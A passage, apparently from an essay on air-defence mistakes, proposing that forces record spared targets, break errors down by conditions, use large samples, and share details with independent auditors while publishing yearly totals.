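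- tracks that a crew targeted and then spared, which show how often a further check prevented a mistake.

They would also need to break these counts down by equipment faults, traffic and time since the last attack. Large samples would still be necessary, because one mistaken engagement in 200 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

Armed forces may worry that publishing such counts would show an enemy when defenders are likely to hesitate. They could give the details to independent auditors and publish only yearly totals, much as Hart and Goldwater did for missile-warning conferences in 1980.
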